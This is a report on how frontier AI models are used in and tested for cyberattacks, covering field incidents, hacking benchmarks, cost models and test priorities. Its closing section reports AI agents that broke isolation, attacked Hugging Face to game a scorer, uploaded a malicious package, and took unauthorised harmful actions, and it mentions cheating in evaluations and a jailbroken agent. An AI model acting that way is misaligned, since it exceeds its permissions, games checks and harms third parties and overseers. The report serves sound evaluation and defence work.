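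The operation also took little human labour. The operator typed 1,951 prompts. If each took two minutes, including reading the results, that would be 65 hours of work. Those hours would cost about $390 at the wages of i-Soon's hackers, compared with an estimated $12,000 to $18,000 for the models. At a salary of $500,000 a year, they would cost about $16,000, roughly as much as the models. Neither labour figure includes setting up the agents, which is a fixed cost.

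Repeating one attack against many targets costs far less than tailoring an attack to each. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reports that an agent took over 1,093 Metabase servers in four weeks. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* reports that the agent's French-speaking operator had targeted 19,979 servers and that the recorded bill for the model was about $27. Each server taken over therefore cost about 2.5 cents, roughly a four-thousandth of the cost per breached retailer. The agent used the same Metabase flaw as the Rhysida affiliate, and the investigation found no zero-days. Once the agent had a working method, software could probably repeat it with little further help from the model.

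A hijacked server may not be worth much, however, because the operator still has to find valuable data on it and turn that data into money. The same agent also took over the whole Windows network of a French local government body. The operation delivered 7,647 fake tax-fine emails in Belgium, which suggests that fraud was at least one of its aims.

### Spies and hacktivists

Jones (2026), in *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI*, reports that state-linked groups, like criminals, are adopting AI agents. Google has found that some state-linked groups also use AI to sort stolen files.

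Bitdefender's other examples concern malware. Baciu writes that APT36, an espionage group that researchers generally link to Pakistan, used models to write malware in bulk. In the SilkParasite campaign, human engineers used AI to build their tools faster. Both uses lower the cost of tools, which is probably only a small part of total costs for a group that relies on legitimate software already on its victims' systems.

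The shortage of detailed espionage cases doesn't show that spies use AI agents less than criminals do. Spies may avoid agents because agents are easy to detect, but spies are also better than criminals at hiding. Reports on espionage often come out years late, so accounts of intrusions from 2026 may not appear until 2030.

There is hardly any evidence on whether AI helps hacktivists more with publicity or with intrusion. Handala's AI-assisted wiper doesn't settle the question, since Handala appears to be a state persona. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes an attacker who got into the administration pages of 429 websites and took data from four Ukrainian organisations. The choice of Ukraine would fit a hacktivist, a spy or a thief who sells data. Hacktivists could also be using AI to write many of their announcements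 without anyone noticing, because incident investigators study networks rather than Telegram posts.

### Where the 84% comes from

In October 2026, CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The figure comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report*, a survey commissioned by Semperis, which sells security and recovery products.

THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026) describes a Semperis survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries, all from organisations whose work ransomware had disrupted. 40% reported an AI-based attack, and 44% said that attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI systems. The two figures add up to 84%, but only the 40% clearly concerns attackers who used AI, because a criminal can trick a company's chatbot into revealing a password without using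 any AI.

The two figures can be added only if no respondent reported both. If respondents could report both and the two were unrelated, about 66% would have experienced at least one.

The headline also reports a share of victims as a share of attacks. Semperis found that 69% of respondents had been targeted more than once within 12 months. If every organisation had suffered five attacks, and 84% of organisations had faced AI in just one of the five, AI would have played a part in only 17% of attacks.

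Victims are also poorly placed to know whether attackers used AI or how much it helped. Bitdefender had to analyse the timing of individual commands to conclude that the 3AM affiliate had probably used an agent, and most IT departments would not do this. In another survey, published in Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of ransomware victims said that AI made the attack more effective, but they could hardly have known this unless they had also seen the same attack carried out without AI.

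Case reviews produce much smaller numbers. Sophos examined 86 customer cases from the year to June 2026 that its staff had tagged for AI involvement, and confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34. If the same proportion of the survey's 40% were genuine, about 16% of the victims would have faced an AI-based attack. The true share could be higher, because attackers can use AI without leaving a trace of it on the victim's network.

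## Controlled tests of AI models, phase by phase

Laboratory tests, unlike field reports, can compare AI models, because testers can give every model the same task and count how often each one succeeds.

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges from the company Pattern Labs and allowed it 30 commands on each. It solved 11: both of the simplest, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones.

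| Skill | Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% |
| Exploiting flaws | 6.25% |

The model often made simple mistakes in its commands or kept trying small variations of a generic approach. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did better at operational security because those challenges needed fewer long sequences of exact commands.

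Models have since become so good at exploiting flaws that some older tests no longer show differences between them. OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag puzzles and another test, CVE-Bench, for this reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Models seem to have improved much more slowly at avoiding detection.

### Reconnaissance

Most tests of reconnaissance are part of broader tests. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, gives them short tasks in simulated networks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% for that model on these tasks, up from 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the tasks involve firewalls and file servers as well as mapping the network, so the score doesn't measure reconnaissance alone.

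Studying people is a different skill. In the experiment by Lermen and colleagues, AI agents correctly named 67% of the forum users whose identities the researchers had hidden. An intruder like Volt Typhoon also has to study how an organisation works, and Irregular doesn't score that skill separately.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Exploit development has more tests than any other phase. In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in V8, a browser component that runs the code on web pages, along with a description of each flaw and the change that fixed it. The model must then build a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate steps. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried.

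OpenAI warns that this score may be too high because the model's training data may have included these old flaws. It therefore made a version of the test with more recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop is consistent with Astra having partly remembered the old flaws, though the new ones may also be harder.

Another test, ExploitGym, still leaves room for improvement. noze lists these results:

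| Model | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

Attackers often can't see a program's source code. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing the code. Astra solved 88.0% of these tasks on the first attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%.

ExploitBench shows the model where the flaw is, whereas Irregular's FrontierCyber tests whether a model can find a way in by itself. FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

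| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Irregular had to predict each challenge's difficulty, and its predictions seem to be a poor guide to what AI models find hard, except at the top difficulty level.

Astra found several zero-days during the test, including one in a widely used database system and one in a common browser. The browser exploit worked only because Irregular had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that confines a compromised web page. A real attacker would need a second flaw to get past it.

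AI models' skills at finding and exploiting flaws also improve at different rates. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but substantially worse than Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a real jump in exploiting flaws and a less clear gain in finding them. Anthropic says the later Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's own hacking tests. A group like Cl0p needs an exploit that works on hundreds of servers, so a list of possible flaws would save it only part of the work.

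### Getting in

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several cyber ranges. In the first two, the model starts with access to the network, so they reasonably imitate the job of a ransomware affiliate who has bought a login. They don't test whether the model could have got in by itself.

Tests of exploit development cover one way attackers get in, which is through a flaw in a system that outsiders can reach. Attackers also get in by deceiving employees. The hacking benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic list appear to be purely technical, like those that SaferAI used. AISI has developed a separate method for measuring how models help with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

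More tests of deception would be useful, because phishing showed the largest increase in harm in SaferAI's risk models. Besides the cost of writing a tailored email, the tests would have to measure how many people fall for it and how the AI model responds when someone replies with a question.

### Spreading through a network

AISI's range The Last Ones is a simulated company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment.

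The results below come from two AISI publications, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished; 16 steps on average | Never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Never finished |
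| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No success reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Failing one of these tests doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. The April version's failure in Cooling Tower is also weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the office part of the network.

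By December, AISI had a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had passed a security review and in which nobody had deliberately left a way through. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11, and that a technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

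AISI estimates that the easier range would take a human 20 hours. That work would cost about $120 at the wages of i-Soon's hackers and $5,000 at a salary of $500,000 a year, both more than the model costs.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. All the attempts were on Zero Energy's network, so the rate applies only to that network. Another company's network could have fewer weaknesses, or different ones. Thesis9 also reports that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. Irregular's CyScenarioBench is more varied, with ten long attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

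Testers also have to check how a model succeeded. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so counting successes without reading what the model did can overstate its skill.

These results largely settle the experts' disagreement about lateral movement, at least for networks that nobody is monitoring. The NCSC seems to take them seriously, since it responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

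AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so someone using the public version might get much less help. But attackers may not have to wait long for a similarly capable open-weight model, which anyone can download. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though it cautioned that they might take longer to catch up with the more recent jumps in performance.

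### Staying hidden

AISI's first two ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. Zero Energy has a more secure design, but no security team was monitoring it either.

A model's chance of success could be much lower in a defended network. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of alerting a defender, who would then remove the intruder. Only 19% of attempts would get through all 32 steps unnoticed, and Mythos Preview's success rate would fall from 60% to about 12%. With a 1% chance per step, it would fall to about 43%. Tests on a range without defenders can't establish which figure is more realistic.

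AISI plans to test models on ranges that include monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and defenders who respond in real time. It expects that ranges without defences will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

Irregular does test evasion, which it defines as avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools. Here the newer model was hardly better than the older one:

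| Short tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The pattern is the reverse of the one in 2025, when Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at operational security and worst at exploitation. Irregular's tasks fall into the same three types as the Pattern Labs challenges, but the individual tasks and the limits on the models were different. Those differences alone could explain the rise in evasion from 40% to 52%, but the rise in exploitation from 6.25% to 100% is too large for that.

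The evasion score also depends on very few tasks. The three types together contain only 22 tasks, and Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It always succeeded at the other two types, so the two tasks it never solved must both have been evasion tasks. A few more evasion tasks could change the average considerably.

Spies who hold access for years, as Volt Typhoon did, also have to maintain it. AISI's and Irregular's published results include no separate score for maintaining access, and a model has little need to do so in an attack that finishes in five hours. Rodriguez and colleagues complained in 2025 that tests often overlooked evasion and persistence. That criticism still applies to persistence, and only slightly less to evasion.

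### A $0.70 ransomware attack

*Ransomware 3.0*, by researchers at New York University, is one of the few tests of what happens after an attacker reaches the data. Their prototype prompts a language model at each stage and runs the code the model writes. The model surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and writes a ransom note.

The researchers prepared 30 sets of files, ten each for a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. Each set had 200 to 500 files, ten of them sensitive. The researchers tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, one with 20 billion parameters and one with 120 billion.

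| Machine | Sensitive files found by the smaller model | Sensitive files found by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% | 83% |
| Company server | 72% | 78% |
| Industrial controller | 38% | 48% |
| All three | 63% | 69% |

The models did worst on the controller, where an ordinary-looking configuration file can matter more than anything that looks private. They judged files by name, type and location, but the researchers think that identifying the important ones may require reading them. This suggests they could miss the one drawing that shows an attacker how to stop a pumping station.

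These percentages leave out harmless files that a model flags by mistake, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. A model that wrongly flagged one harmless file in 100 would add at most five files in this test, but about 10,000 among the million documents of the engineering firm with 150 employees. Carlini and colleagues counted false hits when they searched the Enron emails, so theirs is the better test of triage. But they looked mainly for passwords, which are much easier to recognise than an important secret.

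The researchers judged that both models wrote convincing ransom notes that mentioned the victim's own files, but no real victim read the notes. The larger model often refused to open the sensitive files it had found, and on the company server it successfully opened them in only 10% of runs. When it refused, it could not use the files' contents in the note.

A full run used about 23,000 tokens, which the researchers price at $0.70. That covers the model's work on a machine the attacker already controls. The prototype doesn't break in, gain higher privileges, spread to other machines, avoid security software, negotiate or collect the money. Some of these steps are hard to test in a laboratory. For example, researchers can't ethically extort a real company to find out whether it would pay.

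The omitted phases probably cost far more than $0.70. If 11.5% of victims pay, as the LockBit panel data showed, a crew has to attack about nine victims to collect one ransom. Running the model against all nine would cost about $6, while access at $1,000 per victim would cost $9,000.

### Negotiation and publicity

None of the hacking benchmarks from OpenAI, Anthropic or Irregular described above appears to measure negotiation. A test would need someone to act as the victim, with a budget, backups and a policy on paying, and the result would depend heavily on how the testers set these. The experts in SaferAI's study doubted that AI would help much with negotiation, but they had no results from such a test.

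Publicity is at least as hard to test. A model can easily draft an announcement for a hacktivist group, but the announcement works only if journalists report it or followers share it. AISI's large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people are relevant to both negotiation and publicity, but changing someone's mind in a conversation is different from getting a company to pay a ransom or getting journalists to cover an attack.

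### 157 people, with and without AI

The tests so far measure what a model can do alone. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that a test should measure how much closer a model brings a particular attacker to a particular harm, given what that attacker already has. The most direct way to measure this is to give some people AI and others none.

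*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a RAND trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

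The challenges formed three complete attack chains. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technically trained participants. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

A trial of this size can miss a large effect. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 20% finished without AI and 38% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from slightly below zero to about 37 points, so the result would be compatible both with AI making no difference and with AI nearly tripling the novices' success rate.

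AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it mainly gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than an advantage at every step. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret, because some of the people who finished with AI might have given up without it.

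Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups.

The trial was a good test of the models available in 2025, but it is weak evidence about today's models. The best of those 2025 models came out before any model had finished The Last Ones. A novice with GPT-6.2 Astra might not need to learn the first steps, if the safeguards let the model do them.

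### Which phases the tests cover

The table gives the newest result for each phase from the tests above. It shows which phases have evidence, but the percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the phases by difficulty.

| Phase | Main tests | Newest result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping networks | Irregular's short tasks, AISI's ranges | GPT-6 Astra: 100% | Good |
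| Studying people and organisations | Lermen and colleagues | 67% of forum users named | Thin |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 on FrontierCyber | Best of all |
| Deceiving employees | AISI's fraud scenarios, experiments with phishing emails | No score for the newest models | Thin |
| Lateral movement | AISI's ranges, CyScenarioBench | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 in Zero Energy | Good, but without defenders |
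| Avoiding detection | Irregular's evasion tasks | GPT-6 Astra: 52% | Thin |
| Keeping access for months or years | No separate test | None | Almost none |
| Triage | *Ransomware 3.0*, Carlini and colleagues | 69% of sensitive files found | Thin |
| Negotiating a ransom | No separate test | None | Almost none |
| Publicity | No separate test | None | Almost none |

The table mostly supports the expectation that triage, long-term upkeep, negotiation and publicity would be the least tested phases, although there is more evidence on triage than on the other three. Avoiding detection and deceiving people are also poorly tested. Developers and governments may run tests they don't publish, so the real gaps could be smaller.

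The least-tested phases also tend to have the oldest results. The evidence on lateral movement dates from December 2026, while the evidence on triage comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. In the seven months between AISI's May results and Zero Energy, the best models went from finishing an easy range six times in ten to finishing a much harder one every time. If they have improved half as much at triage, the 69% figure is already far too low.

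## How the choice of attacker changes a test plan

Published tests cover exploits and lateral movement far better than stealth, triage or extortion, but a developer with a release date can't fill every gap at once. CSIS points out that attackers start with different skills and resources, so the developer also has to decide which attackers to plan for, and there are at least four defensible choices.

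### States, because they can do the most harm

Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, said in a 2026 lecture that his agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May. According to RUSI, the agency believes states were behind about 75% of them. In 2025, the NCSC forecast that, in the near term, only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations.

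The main objection is that such states need AI's help least. The Frontier Model Forum says highly skilled groups may be capable of the greatest harm but may also get less immediate value from AI. A state could also build its own model or steal one, and then a developer's safeguards would not affect it.

But even a modest saving in time can matter to an organisation that is short of trusted operators. In the earlier example, 19 people could maintain access to 300 networks at ten hours per network each month. If AI cut that to seven and a half hours, the same people could maintain access to 400.

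### Criminals, because they are many and short of skilled people

Ransomware groups are listing record numbers of victims. In its 2024 forecast, the NCSC described organised crime groups as skilled in hacking but subject to "some resource constraints". A model that can work inside a network would do the work that ransomware affiliates find hardest to buy.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found that AI had not widely disrupted the market for technical skill by the end of 2025. Criminals used it for click fraud, routine administration and checking code. Fewer ransomware victims now pay, so extra break-ins may earn a crew little.

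The first doubt has weakened since Aur0ra's agents began moving through victims' networks in 2026. A firm whose files are encrypted can lose weeks of work whether or not it pays the ransom, so falling payment rates protect firms only if they lead crews to stop attacking.

### Novices, because they start from almost nothing

AI may only make a skilled crew faster, but it may let a novice carry out attacks they couldn't manage otherwise. Developers' thresholds mostly reflect this concern. The Forum also raises the possibility that many slightly more capable novices could together overwhelm defenders, even if none could carry out a large attack alone.

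Until recently the evidence was against this. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* found that low-skilled criminals got little use from AI coding tools because ready-made scripts served them better. In RAND's trial with 157 people, hardly anyone finished the harder challenges even with AI.

RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each one in under an hour. The whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck.

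This answers much of the objection, but the researchers ran the agents themselves, so no novices took part. One model also saved time and money by using progress that another had left behind on a target. The targets had no active defenders, whom a novice might not know how to avoid.

Data on real misuse suggest that the gap in skill is narrowing. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. On average, the least skilled account holders used about 16 attack techniques and the most skilled about 20, but these counts don't show whether the techniques worked.

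### Nobody in particular

A developer could avoid choosing an attacker by testing whole attacks. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* argues that single-task tests are useful but can't capture real operations, which chain many tasks together. A model that passes single-task tests might still fail to combine the skills, or might find a route through a network that no tester had thought of.

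A test that simulates a whole attack always reflects a particular kind of attacker. A range that imitates a ransomware affiliate hardly resembles a state operation that stays in a water utility's network for five years, or a hacktivist campaign for attention.

The tester also has to choose a budget. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on the institute's first two ranges. Each tenfold increase in compute improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. A budget of $25 per target might be realistic for a credit card thief, but a state trying to break into one particular ministry could spend thousands of times as much.

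A single pass-or-fail result is also hard to act on. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which describes a set of realistic test networks, argues that a good test should show which parts of an attack a model can and cannot do. If testers record each step separately, they can run one attack and then weight the steps differently for each kind of attacker.

### One model, three attackers

The next table does this for an invented model, using invented cost shares that loosely follow the evidence on each type of attacker. For the hacktivist, access includes rented attack traffic.

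| Sub-capability | Share of cost: espionage | Share of cost: ransomware | Share of cost: hacktivism | Cost cut by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 15% | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| Exploits | 25% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Access | 5% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Lateral movement | 10% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Stealth | 25% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Triage | 20% | 10% | 5% | 80% |
| Extortion or publicity | 0% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
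| **Total saving** | **45.5%** | **39.5%** | **41%** | |

Each total is the sum of the phases' shares, each multiplied by that phase's cut. The three totals are so close that the choice of attacker seems to matter little.

The choice of attacker matters much more for the next improvement. Suppose a new model cuts the cost of one sub-capability by ten more percentage points, making stealth, for example, 20% cheaper instead of 10%. The table shows how much more of the original total cost each attacker would save.

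| Ten more points on | Espionage | Ransomware | Hacktivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Lateral movement | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Extortion or publicity | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The present model also leaves each attacker with different costs. Stealth makes up 41% of the spy's remaining costs, access and lateral movement together make up 59% of the ransomware crew's, and publicity makes up 59% of the hacktivist's. Triage was a fifth of the spy's original costs, but the model has already removed most of that, so further progress on triage can save at most another 4% of the original total.

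This suggests that testing should start where much of the attacker's cost remains and the model may soon improve. The 10% threshold that Rodriguez and colleagues used to identify bottlenecks would not narrow the list enough, because five of the spy's seven sub-capabilities reach it. Aguirre and colleagues come closer to this approach when they recommend measuring bottleneck tasks where a little extra help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

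Both halves of the rule are necessary. Exploits and stealth each account for 25% of the spy's costs, and more of the stealth cost remains. But if the developer expects the next model to cut exploit costs by another 20 percentage points and stealth costs by only five, better exploits would save the spy 5% of its total costs and better stealth would save 1.25%, so the exploit test should come first.

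Such expectations can quickly go wrong. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI cut its estimated doubling time for the length of hacking tasks models can complete from eight months to 4.7 months between November 2025 and February 2026. Being very unsure how good a model is at something is another reason to test it. Rerunning a test on which models already score 100% would reveal little, but the evasion scores rest on so few tasks that a better test could give a different result.

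### What the cost shares leave out

Nobody knows exactly what share of an operation's spending goes to each phase. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that attackers don't publish their operating costs and that sources often give widely different values for the same statistic. The share for triage in state espionage is especially uncertain, because it depends on how many of the stolen files analysts read.

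Suppose triage takes 60% of the spy's costs instead of 20%, and every other share halves. Under the same model, the remaining costs are 12% of the original total for triage, 11.25% for stealth and 6.25% for exploits. Stealth still ranks near the top despite its smaller share. A developer can repeat this with several plausible sets of shares and start with the tests that rank highly in most of them.

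Attackers also change their methods when a phase gets cheaper. For example, a crew might buy logins for $1,000 per victim because breaking in with its own exploits would cost $3,000. If AI cut the cost of the exploits by 90%, the crew could switch to them and pay $300. A forecast based on the crew's old cost profile would show no saving, because the crew had spent nothing on exploits.

In Anthropic's data on banned accounts, the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% over the year, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. This may mean that attackers were using AI deeper inside networks, or only that they had switched to another company's model for phishing.

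A share of zero can also mean that an attacker is unable to carry out a phase. The hacktivist in the example spends nothing on lateral movement, so making it easier would save them nothing, but it could let them attempt a hack-and-leak operation for the first time. Profiles of what attackers do now are therefore a poor guide to what novices could do, and tests of whole attacks are a useful check.

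The size of a saving also doesn't measure the harm it could lead to. On the same budgets, the spy in the example could run 1.8 times as many operations, and the ransomware crew and the hacktivist about 1.7 times as many. An increase from 20 ransomware attacks to 33 could put several more firms out of action, but an increase from 1,000 website floods to nearly 1,700 might do little damage if most of the websites stay up.

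Finally, a phase that takes little of the budget can still decide whether the attack succeeds. Suppose the spy's operation costs 100 units when everything works the first time. Reconnaissance, exploits and access take 45 of those units, including 5 for access, and the other 55 are spent after the break-in. If only one attempt in five gets in, and each failure wastes all 45 units, a successful operation costs 280 units on average. Making access free would save 25 of them, or 9%. A model that raised the success rate to three in five would cut the average cost to 130 units, a saving of 54%.

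To limit the number of questions in its study, SaferAI did not ask its human experts about risk factors with a starting probability of at least 85%. Even perfect help with such a step can raise the overall chance of success by no more than about 18%, so a test plan can skip these steps too. But a step that usually fails deserves a test even if the attacker spends almost nothing on it.

### A state behind a hacktivist name

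When a state runs a hacktivist persona, the weights depend on how much of the work each team does. In the earlier example based on Handala, one team broke in and kept the access for a year, and a second team did only 6% of the work. Combining 94% of the espionage profile with 6% of the hacktivism profile gives stealth a share of 23.5% and publicity 3%. A developer who planned only for the hacktivist group that claimed the attack would misdirect nearly all the testing effort.

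If the state and the hacktivists each bear half the cost, as might happen when a state funds a real group, stealth falls to 12.5% of the total and publicity rises to 25%. The two shares are equal when the state bears two thirds of the cost. If it bears more, the same proportional improvement saves the operation more in stealth than in publicity. Investigators can rarely measure the split this precisely, but they may be able to tell whether an attack needed months of hidden access.

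### What to test first

Steps that take few resources can decide whether an attack succeeds, so a developer should probably run a quick test of every phase before choosing which to test in depth. The priorities below are for the expensive tests, which use realistic networks and people. Sperisen and colleagues think tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warn that such tests are much harder to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

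| Attacker | First tests | Tests that can wait |
|---|---|---|
| State spy or saboteur | Avoiding active defenders, keeping access for weeks, finding and exploiting unknown flaws | Ransom negotiation, publicity |
| Ransomware crew | Getting in, lateral movement against defenders, pressure on victims to pay | Access lasting years, unknown flaws |
| Mass data thief such as Cl0p | Exploits that work on many servers, sorting files and matching them to owners | Lateral movement, long-term access |
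| Hacktivist | Choosing targets, publicity, whole intrusions by novices | Access lasting years |
| State-run persona | The spy's tests, then destructive attacks and publicity | Ransom negotiation |

A developer who can add only one realistic test could start with lateral movement against active defenders. This would measure how well a model does work that ransomware crews do by hand, and whether it can stay hidden, which matters most to spies. The test would be of little use for assessing hacktivist threats, but most hacktivist attacks do little harm.

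For triage, the first step is to repeat the old tests with current models, which costs less. If the models miss few important files and flag few harmless ones, the developer can assume that attackers can already get most of the saving on triage, and spend the money elsewhere.

### AI agents as attackers

All these plans assume that a person intends the attack. CSIS also asks what a model could accomplish for itself, and several incidents in 2026 make this a practical question.

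In July, OpenAI was testing thousands of agents on ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had made contact through a shared message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

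The agents therefore did not want state secrets, money or attention. Some also took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Few criminals would accept that, since a ransomware affiliate earns nothing from a failed attack.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Each run involved a single copy of Claude and lasted 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

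None of the three cost profiles fits these agents. Their developers paid for the computing, and the agents had no labor costs to cut and no ransom to collect, so making a phase of the attack cheaper would not explain why they attacked. Tests of hacking skill can still show how much damage an agent could do, but a separate test is needed to show whether it would attack without permission, for example when its task has no allowed solution and it can reach an outside system.

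Anthropic has since built a test of this kind. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The company is cautious about these rates because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Better isolation would have prevented the four incidents, but it can't replace such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.
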